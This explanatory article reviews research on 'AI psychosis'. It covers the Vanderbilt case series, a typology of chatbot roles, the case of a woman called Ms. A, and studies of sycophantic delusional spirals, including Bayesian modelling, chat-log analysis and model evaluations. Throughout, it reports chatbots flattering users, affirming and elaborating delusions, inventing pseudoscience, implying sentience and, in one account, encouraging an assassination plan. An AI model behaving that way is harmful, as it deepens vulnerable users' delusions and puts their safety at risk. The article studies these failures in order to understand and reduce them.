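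There is little direct evidence for or against this. Contact with a doctor doesn't seem to keep young people away from chatbots. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.9 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice, after adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics. Most of them presumably didn't have psychosis, and people with more problems are likely to seek help from both doctors and chatbots. As the 19-year-old's case illustrates, a prescription protects patients only if they take the medicine.

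Finally, a small part of the 61% follows from the definitions. Vanderbilt's three catalyst cases were first episodes by definition, because those patients had no earlier symptoms. Without them, 14 of 25 patients, or 56%, were in a first episode. The odds ratio falls from 7.2 to 5.9 against neutral users and from 3.9 to 3.2 against AI-themed delusions, and the lower end of the interval for the second comparison drops to 1.02. The definition therefore explains some of the difference between groups, but not most of it.

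### How researchers could separate the explanations

The easiest step would be for the Vanderbilt team, or anyone with similar records, to count the missing first-episode patients and calculate the actual risks. That would show whether the recorded risk is higher in first episodes, but not why.

To find out why, researchers would need to compare patients who differ in one respect at a time:

| Explanation | Useful comparison | Expected result if the explanation is right |
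|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis makes people more vulnerable | First and later episodes in untreated patients of similar age and chatbot use | Higher risk in first episodes |
| Younger people use chatbots more | First and later episodes in patients of the same age with similar chatbot use | Little or no difference |
| Doctors take fuller histories from new patients | First and later episodes, with the same questions put to every patient | Little or no difference |
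| Treatment protects patients with earlier episodes | Relapses on and off medication | Higher risk off medication, close to that of a first episode |

Standard questions would be the most valuable improvement because they would help with every row. At the start of every episode, a clinic could ask each patient which chatbots he uses, for how long, what he talks about with them, and whether that includes his unusual experiences. Some patients would still hide their conversations, but the gaps in the records would depend less on how curious the doctor was.

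Such a study would have to be large. If 1% of first-episode patients had AI psychosis, a clinic with 300 first-episode patients would have about three cases, far too few to divide by age and treatment. Several hospitals would have to pool their data and use the same definitions.

Chat logs could help show whether psychosis or chatbot use came first, which Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at UCSF, calls a "chicken and egg" problem. Because the logs are dated, researchers could compare the day a strange idea first appears in a conversation with the day the family first noticed a change. They could also check whether people in a first episode ask a chatbot to explain their experiences more often than people who are relapsing, as Sheffield's account implies. UCSF is running a study with Stanford University that it hopes will help explain how psychosis and chatbot use are connected (UCSF,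 2026).

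## "Induced": whether the chatbot starts, worsens or only colours the illness

The raters judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in only three of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, although Psychiatric News called the cases "AI-induced psychosis". Most of the others were already ill, and the question for them is what difference the chatbot made to the illness.

### Four roles a chatbot can play

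The raters took their categories from Flathers, Roux and Torous, who argue in *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* that the popular label lumps together events that need different responses from doctors and technology companies. Their abstract, which Torous's research group, the Division of Digital Psychiatry in Boston, has posted online, gives four cases and four roles:

- Catalyst: the chatbot sets off symptoms in someone who was previously healthy. A father asked a chatbot about pi and went on talking to it for more than 300 hours, by which time he had delusions about mathematical formulas that could alter reality.
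- Amplifier: the chatbot worsens symptoms that already exist. An Australian woman in the early stages of psychosis got worse when a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs.
- Co-author: the chatbot helps to develop a harmful story. A man broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow after an AI companion had encouraged his plan for an assassination.
- Object: the chatbot becomes the focus of the delusion. A Florida man lost access to a ChatGPT persona, and his grief ended in a fatal encounter with the police.

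In the Harvard Gazette, Torous uses the 2021 Windsor case to illustrate the co-author role. The other three pairings follow the most natural reading of the definitions, but the cases don't fit them exactly. The father's theory grew over 300 hours of conversation, so the chatbot was arguably his co-author as well as the catalyst.

The roles overlap because they describe different aspects of a case. "Catalyst" and "amplifier" refer to when the symptoms began, "co-author" to how the conversation developed, and "object" to the content of the belief. A single patient can easily fit a role in each of these three categories.

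The definitions also differ between accounts. In the *Gazette*, Torous calls a chatbot an amplifier only when the patient has a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Bergson and colleagues required only that symptoms existed before the chatbot worsened them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, applies the term to early symptoms that come before a full illness. In Torous's definition of the co-author role, the chatbot encourages the user to take risky actions, while in the Vanderbilt definition it only has to develop a harmful narrative through repeated exchanges. A woman who spends a month writing the history of her past lives with a chatbot, and does nothing dangerous, might fit the Vanderbilt definition but not Torous's.

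The object role is the hardest to classify. Torous imagines a person developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. He thinks this person would probably still develop schizophrenia if someone took the chatbot away. In that example, the chatbot colours the illness without making it worse. Yet all six of Vanderbilt's object cases belong to a group defined by chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. Perhaps the raters saw the chatbot as an amplifier in those cases too.

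Bergson and his colleague Margaret Achee assigned the roles separately and agreed on 83.3% of their ratings. Assuming each used the labels in the final proportions, they would have agreed on about 47% of patients by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.7. That is respectable agreement, but both raters could still be wrong about a patient whose notes leave out how the illness began.

### How a first episode can involve older symptoms

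Most of the patients in the Vanderbilt study were in their first psychotic episode, yet in most cases the raters called the chatbot an amplifier, meaning that it had worsened symptoms that were already there. At least seven patients were in both groups. Seventeen were in a first episode, and the catalyst cases, the object cases and the one unclassified patient total only 10.

A chatbot can be an "amplifier" in a "first-episode" case because the two terms refer to different times. "First episode" refers to the patient's first contact with psychiatrists for psychosis, while "amplifier" refers to the patient's state when the chatbot began to do harm. For example, a student might start to suspect her flatmates in January, take her suspicions to ChatGPT in April and go to hospital in June. She would be a first-episode patient because no psychiatrist had seen her for psychosis before June, and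 the chatbot would be an amplifier because she was already suspicious before April. People commonly have psychotic symptoms for more than a year before treatment, so this order of events is probably ordinary.

Under Torous's stricter definition, she could not be an amplifier case, because nobody had documented any psychosis before June. Her suspicions came first, so she isn't a catalyst case either. The Vanderbilt wording does cover her, since Bergson and colleagues write that chatbots may amplify "emerging or pre-existing symptoms".

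Of the 28 patients, 24 had a history of outpatient psychiatric treatment, 25 had taken psychiatric drugs and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. So at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients had been outpatients and at least five had been in hospital, presumably for conditions such as depression or anxiety. The published table doesn't separate outpatient care before the psychosis began from care after it, so some of that care may have come later. Still, few of these patients were "previously healthy" in the ordinary sense.

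The catalyst count of three in 28 may be too low if the raters took "previously healthy" literally. A man who had once seen a therapist for panic attacks could not then be a catalyst case, even if he had never had a strange belief before he started using the chatbot. The count may also be too high, because a short note can easily leave out early signs, such as odd remarks that a patient's sister noticed months earlier. It is therefore weak evidence about how often chatbots start psychosis.

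### Symptom, cause or something in between

Karthik Sarma, the UCSF psychiatry resident who called the relationship a chicken-and-egg problem, set out three possibilities in an interview with UCSF.

Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of the illness. Sarma has a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic, and nobody would say the showers cause the mania. Someone who is sleeping two hours a night and full of ideas may likewise talk to a chatbot until morning because everyone else is asleep.

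Chatbot use could also cause psychosis in a person with no particular predisposition to it. Sarma compares this with the effect of sleep loss or certain drugs.

Or chatbot use could make things worse for people who were already predisposed. They might have become ill anyway, but they "got sick faster" or became sicker than they otherwise would have.

Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a loop that combines the first and last of these. A vulnerable person is drawn into intensive chatbot use, and the use then compounds the illness. Each possibility predicts a different order of events:

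| Possibility | Expected order | If the person stops using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Use is a symptom | Early signs of illness, then heavier use | The illness continues much as before |
| Use is a cause | Heavy use by someone who is well, then symptoms | If they stop early enough, the illness never develops |
| Use worsens an illness or vulnerability | Mild symptoms or known risk, then heavier use, then a sharp decline | The decline slows, but some symptoms may remain |
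| Each feeds the other | Symptoms and use rise by turns | Both ease, unless the illness can now sustain itself |

It is hard to establish whether heavy chatbot use or psychosis came first. The earliest signs of psychosis are easy to miss, so heavy use may seem to come before the illness when it was the first sign anyone noticed.

Something else may also cause both the chatbot use and the symptoms. A bereaved woman might sleep badly and want someone to talk to at night. Her chatbot use and her symptoms would then rise together even if neither affected the other. A chatbot could also do harm without agreeing with anything the user says. Torous describes people who overuse AI, stay up all night and withdraw from others, and he thinks these habits can push a genetically predisposed person into psychosis.

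An episode that a chatbot brings forward is particularly hard to tell from one that it causes. Suppose a man who would have become psychotic at 25 does so at 22, after a month of intense conversations with a chatbot. Everything observable about him at 22 is consistent with the chatbot having caused his psychosis, and nobody can observe whether he would have become psychotic later without it. The earlier onset still harms him, since he may lose his last years at university.

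Sarma has since become more openly doubtful that chatbots cause psychosis on their own. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (autumn 2026), he says chatbot use could be a direct cause of psychosis, a symptom of it or something that makes it worse. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors or underlying vulnerability, "but we don't know for sure". The magazine's own short answer to the question in its title is "Probably not".

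### The case of Ms. A

The best-documented case in which a chatbot may have started a psychosis is that of a 26-year-old woman whom Pierre and colleagues, including Sarma, call Ms. A. Her doctors had her chat logs, so they could read what the chatbot told her and in what order.

Ms. A worked in medicine and had never had psychosis or mania. She had depression, generalised anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had learned how language models work through her studies and her job, but had never used a chatbot.

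She began using GPT-4o after a long on-call shift that left her with what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit". She asked it some mundane questions and others about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find".

During another night without sleep, she told the chatbot more about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it replied, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

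A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, talking fast and jumping between ideas. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors withheld the methylphenidate, gradually reduced the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. She improved on the third, cariprazine, and went home after seven days without delusions.

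Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and asked it to act as a therapist. By then ChatGPT had switched her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after her first hospital stay, after a period of poor sleep caused by air travel, her delusions about her brother returned. She also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She went back into hospital, restarted cariprazine and left after three days.

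| | Before the first admission | In hospital, as she recovered | Before the second admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Severe loss after a shift, then another sleepless night | Clonazepam when she needed help sleeping | Little sleep because of travel |
| Methylphenidate | Taking it | Withheld | Taking it again |
| Venlafaxine | Taking it | Gradually reduced | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Cariprazine, after two others | Stopped |
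| ChatGPT | New user of GPT-4o | Use not described | Long conversations, now with GPT-5 |

Pierre told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the belief about her brother arose only during the night of immersive chatbot use and that "there was no precursor". If so, the chatbot was present when the delusion began, in a person with no earlier psychosis. That is much better evidence than a note that a patient "uses ChatGPT a lot". According to the logs, the chatbot also supplied material, such as the resurrection tools, that made the idea seem practical. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusion, unlike a television that merely features in one.

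The logs are less clear about who began it. Ms. A was the first to mention her brother, the hidden AI version of him and the magical energy, but the logs don't show when the idea first occurred to her. Her phrase "supposed to find" may reflect a sense of being chosen or guided, which is common in early psychosis, though a grieving sister might use the same words without being ill.

Her sleep loss began before she first opened a chatbot. Pierre and colleagues think she had either brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep and "behavioral activation". If it was mania, the second sleepless night at the keyboard could have been an early symptom, like the showers Sarma's patient took. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who did not treat her, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause, but that its replies seemed to reinforce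 her emerging delusions and may have contributed to them.

Even her place in the typology is uncertain. Torous's spoken definition of a catalyst requires that the person had no history of psychotic illness, which fits her. But the published definition requires a "previously healthy" person, and she had three psychiatric diagnoses.

### The tests for a drug

Psychiatrists already have a procedure for deciding whether something outside the patient brought on a psychosis, because they often have to decide whether a drug did. Under the American diagnostic manual, they check whether the symptoms began during or soon after intoxication, withdrawal or exposure to a medicine, and whether the substance can produce them. The drug is less likely to be the cause if the symptoms began before the patient took it, or if they continue for about a month or more after the patient stops. People who investigate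 drug side effects also check whether a bigger dose makes the reaction worse, and whether the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again.

The timing in Ms. A's case fits ChatGPT as a cause fairly well. She became psychotic within days of first using it, whereas she had been prescribed methylphenidate for a condition that predated the episode. But her sleep loss was just as recent. The case for ChatGPT is also weaker in another respect, because doctors have long known that stimulants and severe sleep loss can produce psychosis, while whether a chatbot can is in dispute.

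The dose of a chatbot is hard to define, because it could be measured in hours, messages or the number of times the chatbot agreed with a false belief. The father who asked about pi talked to a chatbot for more than 300 hours, while Ms. A seems to have used one for a few days. This difference doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, since people also differ in their sensitivity to drugs. The larger problem is that psychosis can increase the dose. Longer conversations would be linked to more severe illness if chatbots caused harm, but also if the sickest people talked for longest.

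Recovery after stopping the chatbot is hard to interpret because patients almost never change only that. Ms. A's doctors also changed three kinds of medicine and helped her sleep, and an antipsychotic can relieve delusions whatever set them off. Recovery within days of giving up the chatbot, without medication, would be stronger evidence of the chatbot's role, though brief psychoses sometimes clear up by themselves.

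Her relapse, at first sight the most persuasive part of the case, has several possible causes. *Characterizing the spiral* says it came after she went back to the chatbot and stopped her antipsychotic, but leaves out the stimulant and the lost sleep. She stopped methylphenidate, recovered, started it again and relapsed, so the test of re-exposure points to it as much as to ChatGPT. Sleep loss follows the same pattern. Stopping the cariprazine could also have been enough to let the illness return.

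Pierre and colleagues treat the relapse as evidence against a strong causal role for the chatbot, because the second set of delusions arose "largely without encouragement" from it. A defender of the causal view could reply that the first conversation had formed the belief and that lack of sleep only revived it. If so, the relapse cannot test the effect of re-exposure, because the chatbot's behaviour the second time did not matter.

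In 2019, Psychiatric News reported a meta-analysis that linked substance-induced psychosis with a higher risk of schizophrenia. So even when doctors call a psychosis drug-induced, the patient may have an underlying vulnerability. The preprint *Every Way In* classifies drugs, sleep deprivation and chronic stress as distinct pathways to psychosis, each with its own mechanism, but a patient can be on several at once, and Ms. A was on at least two.

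A chatbot is easier to investigate than a drug in one respect, because a chat log records the content of each exposure and its time to the minute. A urine test can show that a patient took cannabis, but not what he was thinking when he took it.

### How far the experts disagree

Those who think chatbots mainly worsen an existing vulnerability can point to a 2026 review in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, led by Hamilton Morrin of King's College London, who also led the Human Line Project study. It draws on 20 cases from media reports and describes a typical course from ordinary use, through a gradual drift away from reality, to changes in behaviour. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) conclude in a conference summary, *Delusions by design?*, that current evidence suggests chatbots reinforce delusional beliefs rather than cause new schizophrenia. According to the review's preprint, also called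 *Delusions by design?*, it is unclear whether chatbots have produced, or can produce, psychosis more generally in someone who wasn't already vulnerable.

Press accounts often leave out medical history, so the review can't settle whether everyone affected was already vulnerable. Someone described as previously well may have had a vulnerability that the story didn't mention.

Pierre is more willing to say that a chatbot can be involved in a new psychosis, and offers Ms. A as an example. But he and his colleagues write only that new delusions can emerge "in the setting of" immersive chatbot use, and they list her risk factors. They don't say that she would have stayed well if she had been healthy and rested, or that she developed schizophrenia. Her delusions cleared within days of treatment. Even if a chatbot contributed to a new psychosis in her case, Morrin's conclusion about schizophrenia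 would still stand.

The remaining dispute depends on what "vulnerable" means. Pierre and colleagues suggest that hidden predispositions might include undiagnosed illness, a family history of psychosis, recent stress and lack of sleep. They also mention caffeine, belief in the paranormal, a tendency to be impressed by profound-sounding nonsense, and a willingness to indulge in fantasy. Most people have at least one of these. If all of them count, the claim that chatbots harm only vulnerable people is nearly impossible to refute and much less reassuring. To make the claim useful, researchers would have to specify the risk factors in advance and show that people without them use chatbots just as heavily and stay well.

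In *Characterizing the spiral*, Morrin, Thomas Pollak (another member of the review team) and Marc Augustin allow that chatbot use might lead to delusions in people who were previously healthy. They suggest that these people may develop delusions by a different route from people with existing psychosis, perhaps more like someone gradually drawn into a conspiracy theory or a cult, away from anyone who would disagree. If so, they might also need different treatment. This is a hypothesis, and the three state that no reported case has established a causal link between talking to an AI and developing delusions.

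A third view, close to that of *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, is that chatbots mostly supply the subject matter of delusions. Akanksha Dadlani, a Stanford psychiatrist, told Live Science that AI may be a new medium for psychotic beliefs rather than a new mechanism of illness. Vanderbilt's 28 patients with AI-themed delusions and no documented chatbot use fit this view well, because they suggest that a person can build a delusion around AI without talking to a chatbot. Ms. A's case fits it less well. Her grief and her brother's profession could have given her the theme, but the chatbot also answered her at four in the morning and told her that the door was waiting for her to knock again.

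For most patients, the view that chatbots worsen an existing illness or vulnerability has the best support. It fits the Vanderbilt ratings and doesn't assume that conversation alone can make a healthy person psychotic. The case that chatbots start the illness is weaker but not negligible. A chatbot might be the final trigger for someone with several other risk factors, who might otherwise have slept, recovered and never seen a psychiatrist.

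### Matching chat logs to medical records

UCSF and Stanford University are running a study that could date some of these events. When UCSF announced it in January 2026, the researchers planned to analyse the chat logs of patients with mental illness and compare them with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. By the autumn, the team was inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatry and behavioural health clinics to send in their chat logs, Sarma told UCSF Magazine.

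The researchers want to know whether the logs contain markers of particular illnesses. People with depression, for example, might use different words, or write more or less than before. The team also plans to examine conversations that seem unusual or unsafe and work out how they relate to the person's illness. Sarma hopes some markers might predict an acute crisis. Companies could then use those markers to restrict access or, for children, alert parents.

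Patients who have had several episodes may be the most useful for studying cause. Researchers could compare a man's chatbot conversations in the month before each relapse with those from months when he stayed well. His genes and childhood are the same in both, so they can't explain a difference. His sleep could, but the times of his messages would show roughly when he was awake. If his use rose only after he had begun writing strangely, that would suggest that the use was a symptom. If it rose while his messages still made sense, and his ideas changed during the conversations, the chatbot would be more likely to have played a causal role.

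The study recruits people who are already patients, so by itself it can't show how many others had similar conversations and remained well. Patients who agree to share their logs may differ from those who refuse, and a patient who thinks a chatbot is spying on him has a reason to refuse. Some will have deleted the conversations that matter most. Because the researchers observe chatbot use without changing it, they will still have to infer what would have happened if a patient had logged off and slept instead.

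## How an agreeable chatbot could strengthen a delusion, and whether GPT-4o did

In 18 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, the raters judged that a chatbot had worsened symptoms the patient already had. They read medical notes rather than the conversations, so they couldn't determine how a chatbot might worsen symptoms. The usual explanation is a loop in which a worried user and an agreeable chatbot lead each other further from reality. Researchers have studied this loop with a mathematical model, real chat logs and tests of particular chatbots. Some of their results bear on whether GPT-4o was responsible for many of the Vanderbilt cases.

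### The loop, step by step

Suppose a man has begun to feel that his neighbour is watching him, and one night he mentions it to a chatbot.

1. He voices the suspicion. The neighbour often parks opposite his window, he writes, and he wonders why.
2. The chatbot affirms the suspicion and elaborates on it. It tells him to trust his instincts and adds that people who spy on others often vary their routines.
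3. He checks. Everybody's routine varies a little, so he soon finds an example and returns with more conviction.
4. The earlier messages are still part of the conversation, so the next reply takes the spying for granted and builds on it.

Dohnány and colleagues call this a "technological folie à deux", after the condition in which one person takes on another's delusions. *Characterizing the spiral* summarises their account as "bidirectional belief amplification", in which the user's biases and the chatbot's tendencies reinforce each other. The user's biases include noticing mainly what confirms a belief and treating the program as a person. Dohnány and colleagues also produced such a loop in a simulation, between a sycophantic chatbot and a paranoid user.

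In the second step, the chatbot both accepts the user's belief as true and adds delusional content that the user did not supply. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) call these validation and elaboration in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. *Characterizing the spiral* recounts a press report that gives an example of both. A man asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. It praised his eye and then claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

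A chatbot can also validate a belief without flattering the user. When Nicholls and colleagues scored replies from five models, praise for the user did not consistently accompany the dangerous behaviours, and some of the most damaging replies contained no praise. In those replies, the model treated the delusion as fact and answered accordingly. Training a chatbot only to stop flattering users might therefore leave much of the problem in place.

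The fourth step depends on how much of a conversation the model can use. The original ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, so it lost the start of a conversation after a few exchanges. GPT-4o's limit was about 30 times higher, and some later models can handle more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

People in a first episode might be especially easy to draw into this loop. The psychiatrist Shitij Kapur, whom Nicholls and colleagues cite, describes psychosis as a state in which ordinary things start to feel urgently significant, and a delusion forms as the person tries to explain why. A chatbot can supply an explanation just when the person is looking for one. This theory fits Julia Sheffield's description of people "hungry for answers", but so far researchers have tested it mostly without patients.

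The man with the neighbour might have become more suspicious every week even without a chatbot. But *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that escalation in simulated conversations was much weaker when the chatbot received a running score of how delusional the user's language had become. So a chatbot's replies can affect a simulated conversation, but it is harder to establish whether they affect a patient's illness.

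### Why a careful reasoner could be misled

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether only someone who reasons badly would fall into such a loop. The model's imaginary user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she adjusts her beliefs by exactly the right amount for the evidence she thinks she has.

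The arithmetic is easiest to follow with odds. A Bayesian multiplies the odds of a belief by the strength of each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the belief is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

Suppose the man thinks there is a 50% chance that his neighbour is spying. The chatbot agrees with his suspicion five times, and he thinks each reply is twice as likely if the neighbour is spying as if he isn't.

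| Agreeing replies | Odds that the neighbour is spying | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

He has multiplied correctly, but he has given each reply the wrong weight. If the chatbot was only agreeing with him, it would have sent the same replies whether or not the neighbour was spying. The two chances in the formula are then equal, so each reply multiplies the odds by one, and after five replies the odds should still be 1 to 1.

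Chandra and colleagues' full model makes these assumptions:

- The user is undecided between two answers to one question, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. She starts at 50%.
- In each round she states an opinion, with a probability that matches her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
- The chatbot looks at two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
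- In some rounds the chatbot is impartial and reports one of the facts at random. In the others it is sycophantic and says whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent something.
- The user believes that every reply is impartial.

With these numbers, each reply counts as 1.5-to-1 evidence, so five agreeing replies would bring her to about 88% confidence. She needs 12 more replies for a false belief than against it to become 99% sure of it, which Chandra and colleagues call a "catastrophic delusional spiral". They counted how often this happened in 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy.

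The user almost never became certain of a false answer when the chatbot was impartial. When the chatbot was sycophantic in every round, this happened in half of the conversations, because its replies contained no information about the truth and the user became certain of whichever answer she favoured early on. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds misled significantly more users than an impartial one. Chandra and colleagues cite another group's estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

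They also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random. It misled some users, but at every level it misled fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did. Comparing the two separates the effect of false information from the effect of the loop, because only the sycophantic chatbot's inventions depend on what the user has just said.

### Why truthful replies and warnings don't solve the problem

Chandra and colleagues tested one possible remedy, a chatbot that could report only facts but still chose the ones the user would like. It misled fewer users than the version that invented things, but the number misled still rose with sycophancy.

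Their assumptions show why. Suppose a user says that vaccines are dangerous, when in fact they are safe. An impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports her 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can choose between two facts, so it reports one that supports her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). Most of the facts she hears then support her false belief, even though they are all true.

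This matters more once she leans towards the false answer, because she then states it more often. If the chatbot is sycophantic in every round, most replies still point towards the truth until her confidence in the false answer reaches about 71%. After that, most point away from the truth, and she tends to become more certain of the false answer.

Chandra and colleagues then tried warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She wasn't told how often, so she had to infer that from its replies while also judging whether vaccines are safe. The warning helped a lot. When the chatbot was sycophantic in most rounds, she usually noticed and stopped trusting it. But a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds still misled more warned users than an impartial one did. Its replies were impartial at least half the time, so a rational user couldn't simply ignore them.

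The two remedies together didn't eliminate the effect either. The truthful sycophant misled a user who had received a warning even more than the one that invented things, probably because a biased selection of facts is harder to detect than convenient inventions. Real users can also notice sycophancy and carry on. Eugene Torres, the accountant who came to believe he was living in a simulation, eventually suspected his chatbot of it but kept using it. So did Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical breakthrough.

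### What the model leaves out

The model explains how someone can become very confident of something false, which is only part of a delusion. A Bayesian user who is 99% sure would still change her mind given enough good evidence, while a person with a delusion, by definition, holds on to it despite clear evidence. The model also leaves out hallucinations, mania, lost sleep and fear. Chandra and colleagues say they studied only how beliefs form, and that people in reported cases often have other problems, such as withdrawing from friends.

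The user in the model also has nobody else to talk to, and all her evidence comes from the chatbot. Most people have relatives and colleagues to talk to and can see things for themselves. This difference may be why the model fits isolated people best, and it would help to explain why so many people use agreeable chatbots without coming to harm.

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That seems too strong, because someone who thinks chatbots are toys and never believes them would be less rational than the ideal reasoner but much safer. A better reading is that a spiral doesn't require poor reasoning. People with psychosis may be at greater risk than the model suggests, since *Characterizing the spiral* notes that they tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence. A man who starts out 50% sure of a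 belief and takes each reply as 10-to-1 evidence for it would be more than 99% sure after two replies.

### What real conversations contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came to the study through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

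There were too many messages to classify by hand, so the researchers had a language model check each one for 28 features. They compared its decisions with their own on a sample of 20 messages for each feature. For some of these features, the table gives the average share of messages that had them. The last column shows how often most of the human raters agreed when the model marked a feature as present.

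| Feature | Share of messages | Human raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

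The figure for sentience is fairly reliable, but the figure for grand significance could easily be several times too high. All of the users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot said or implied that it was. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56.4% of those cases.

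Some of the results seem to show this loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. A romantic message from either side also predicted that more than twice as many messages would follow, compared with other messages at the same relative point in a conversation.

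These are correlations, and the comparison exaggerates them because "as usual" means the average across all messages, including those about work or recipes. In an already romantic conversation, both sides will write romantic messages, even if neither is responding to the other's last one. Likewise, a deeply involved user will both declare his love and keep typing. Moore and colleagues say that further research is needed to show cause and effect.

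The researchers also didn't compare these logs with those of ordinary users, and a chatbot may affirm 65% of what ordinary users say too. They excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the results describe these spirals but can't show how often they happen. They also have no diagnoses for most of the users, so it is unclear how many would have met Vanderbilt's definition of AI psychosis.

Even so, Moore and colleagues' logs are useful because co-authorship seems common in them, while the Vanderbilt study's raters put at most one patient in the co-author category. In one case, a user asked for striking insights about reality, and the chatbot invented a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user and the chatbot then developed together.

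### How ChatGPT answered psychotic messages

Shen and colleagues tested the second step of the loop directly on 28 and 29 August 2025. They wrote 79 messages containing psychotic symptoms, based on an interview that clinicians use to identify people at clinical high risk, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. They sent every message to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

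All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. The preprint, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, gives these odds ratios for a worse rating, compared with ordinary messages to the same version:

| Version of ChatGPT | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Free version, used without an account | 43.4 | 18.4–112.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2 | 6.1–37.2 |
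| GPT-5 Auto | 9.1 | 4.2–21.0 |

Psychiatric News reported the result for GPT-5 Auto as nine times the rate, but the result was nine times the odds. For example, if 5% of replies to ordinary messages had fallen short, an odds ratio of 9.1 would mean that about 32% of replies to psychotic messages did. With the same 5% baseline, the figure for the free version would be about 70%.

GPT-4o did somewhat worse than GPT-5 Auto, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. The free version did worst, which is a concern for first-episode patients because a 19-year-old having a first episode is probably less likely than an office worker to have a paid subscription.

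In an exploratory analysis, grandiose or disorganised messages drew inappropriate replies more often than delusional ones did. A plausible reason is that grandiosity can look like ambition. If a user writes that he is about to change the world, a chatbot trained to be encouraging may congratulate him.

Each test consisted of a single message, so the study didn't measure how a longer conversation would develop. Shen and colleagues also note that at least two new versions of ChatGPT had come out by the time *JAMA Psychiatry* published their results in March 2026.

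### How a long history changes the replies

Nicholls and colleagues tested what happens later in a conversation. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. The team then gave five other models new messages from Lee, including one in which he proposed to stop taking his psychiatric medication. Each model answered with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116, as if the earlier conversation had been its own.

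Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as validating the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risky from the start, with no clear change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
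| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then slipped to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 and stayed high |

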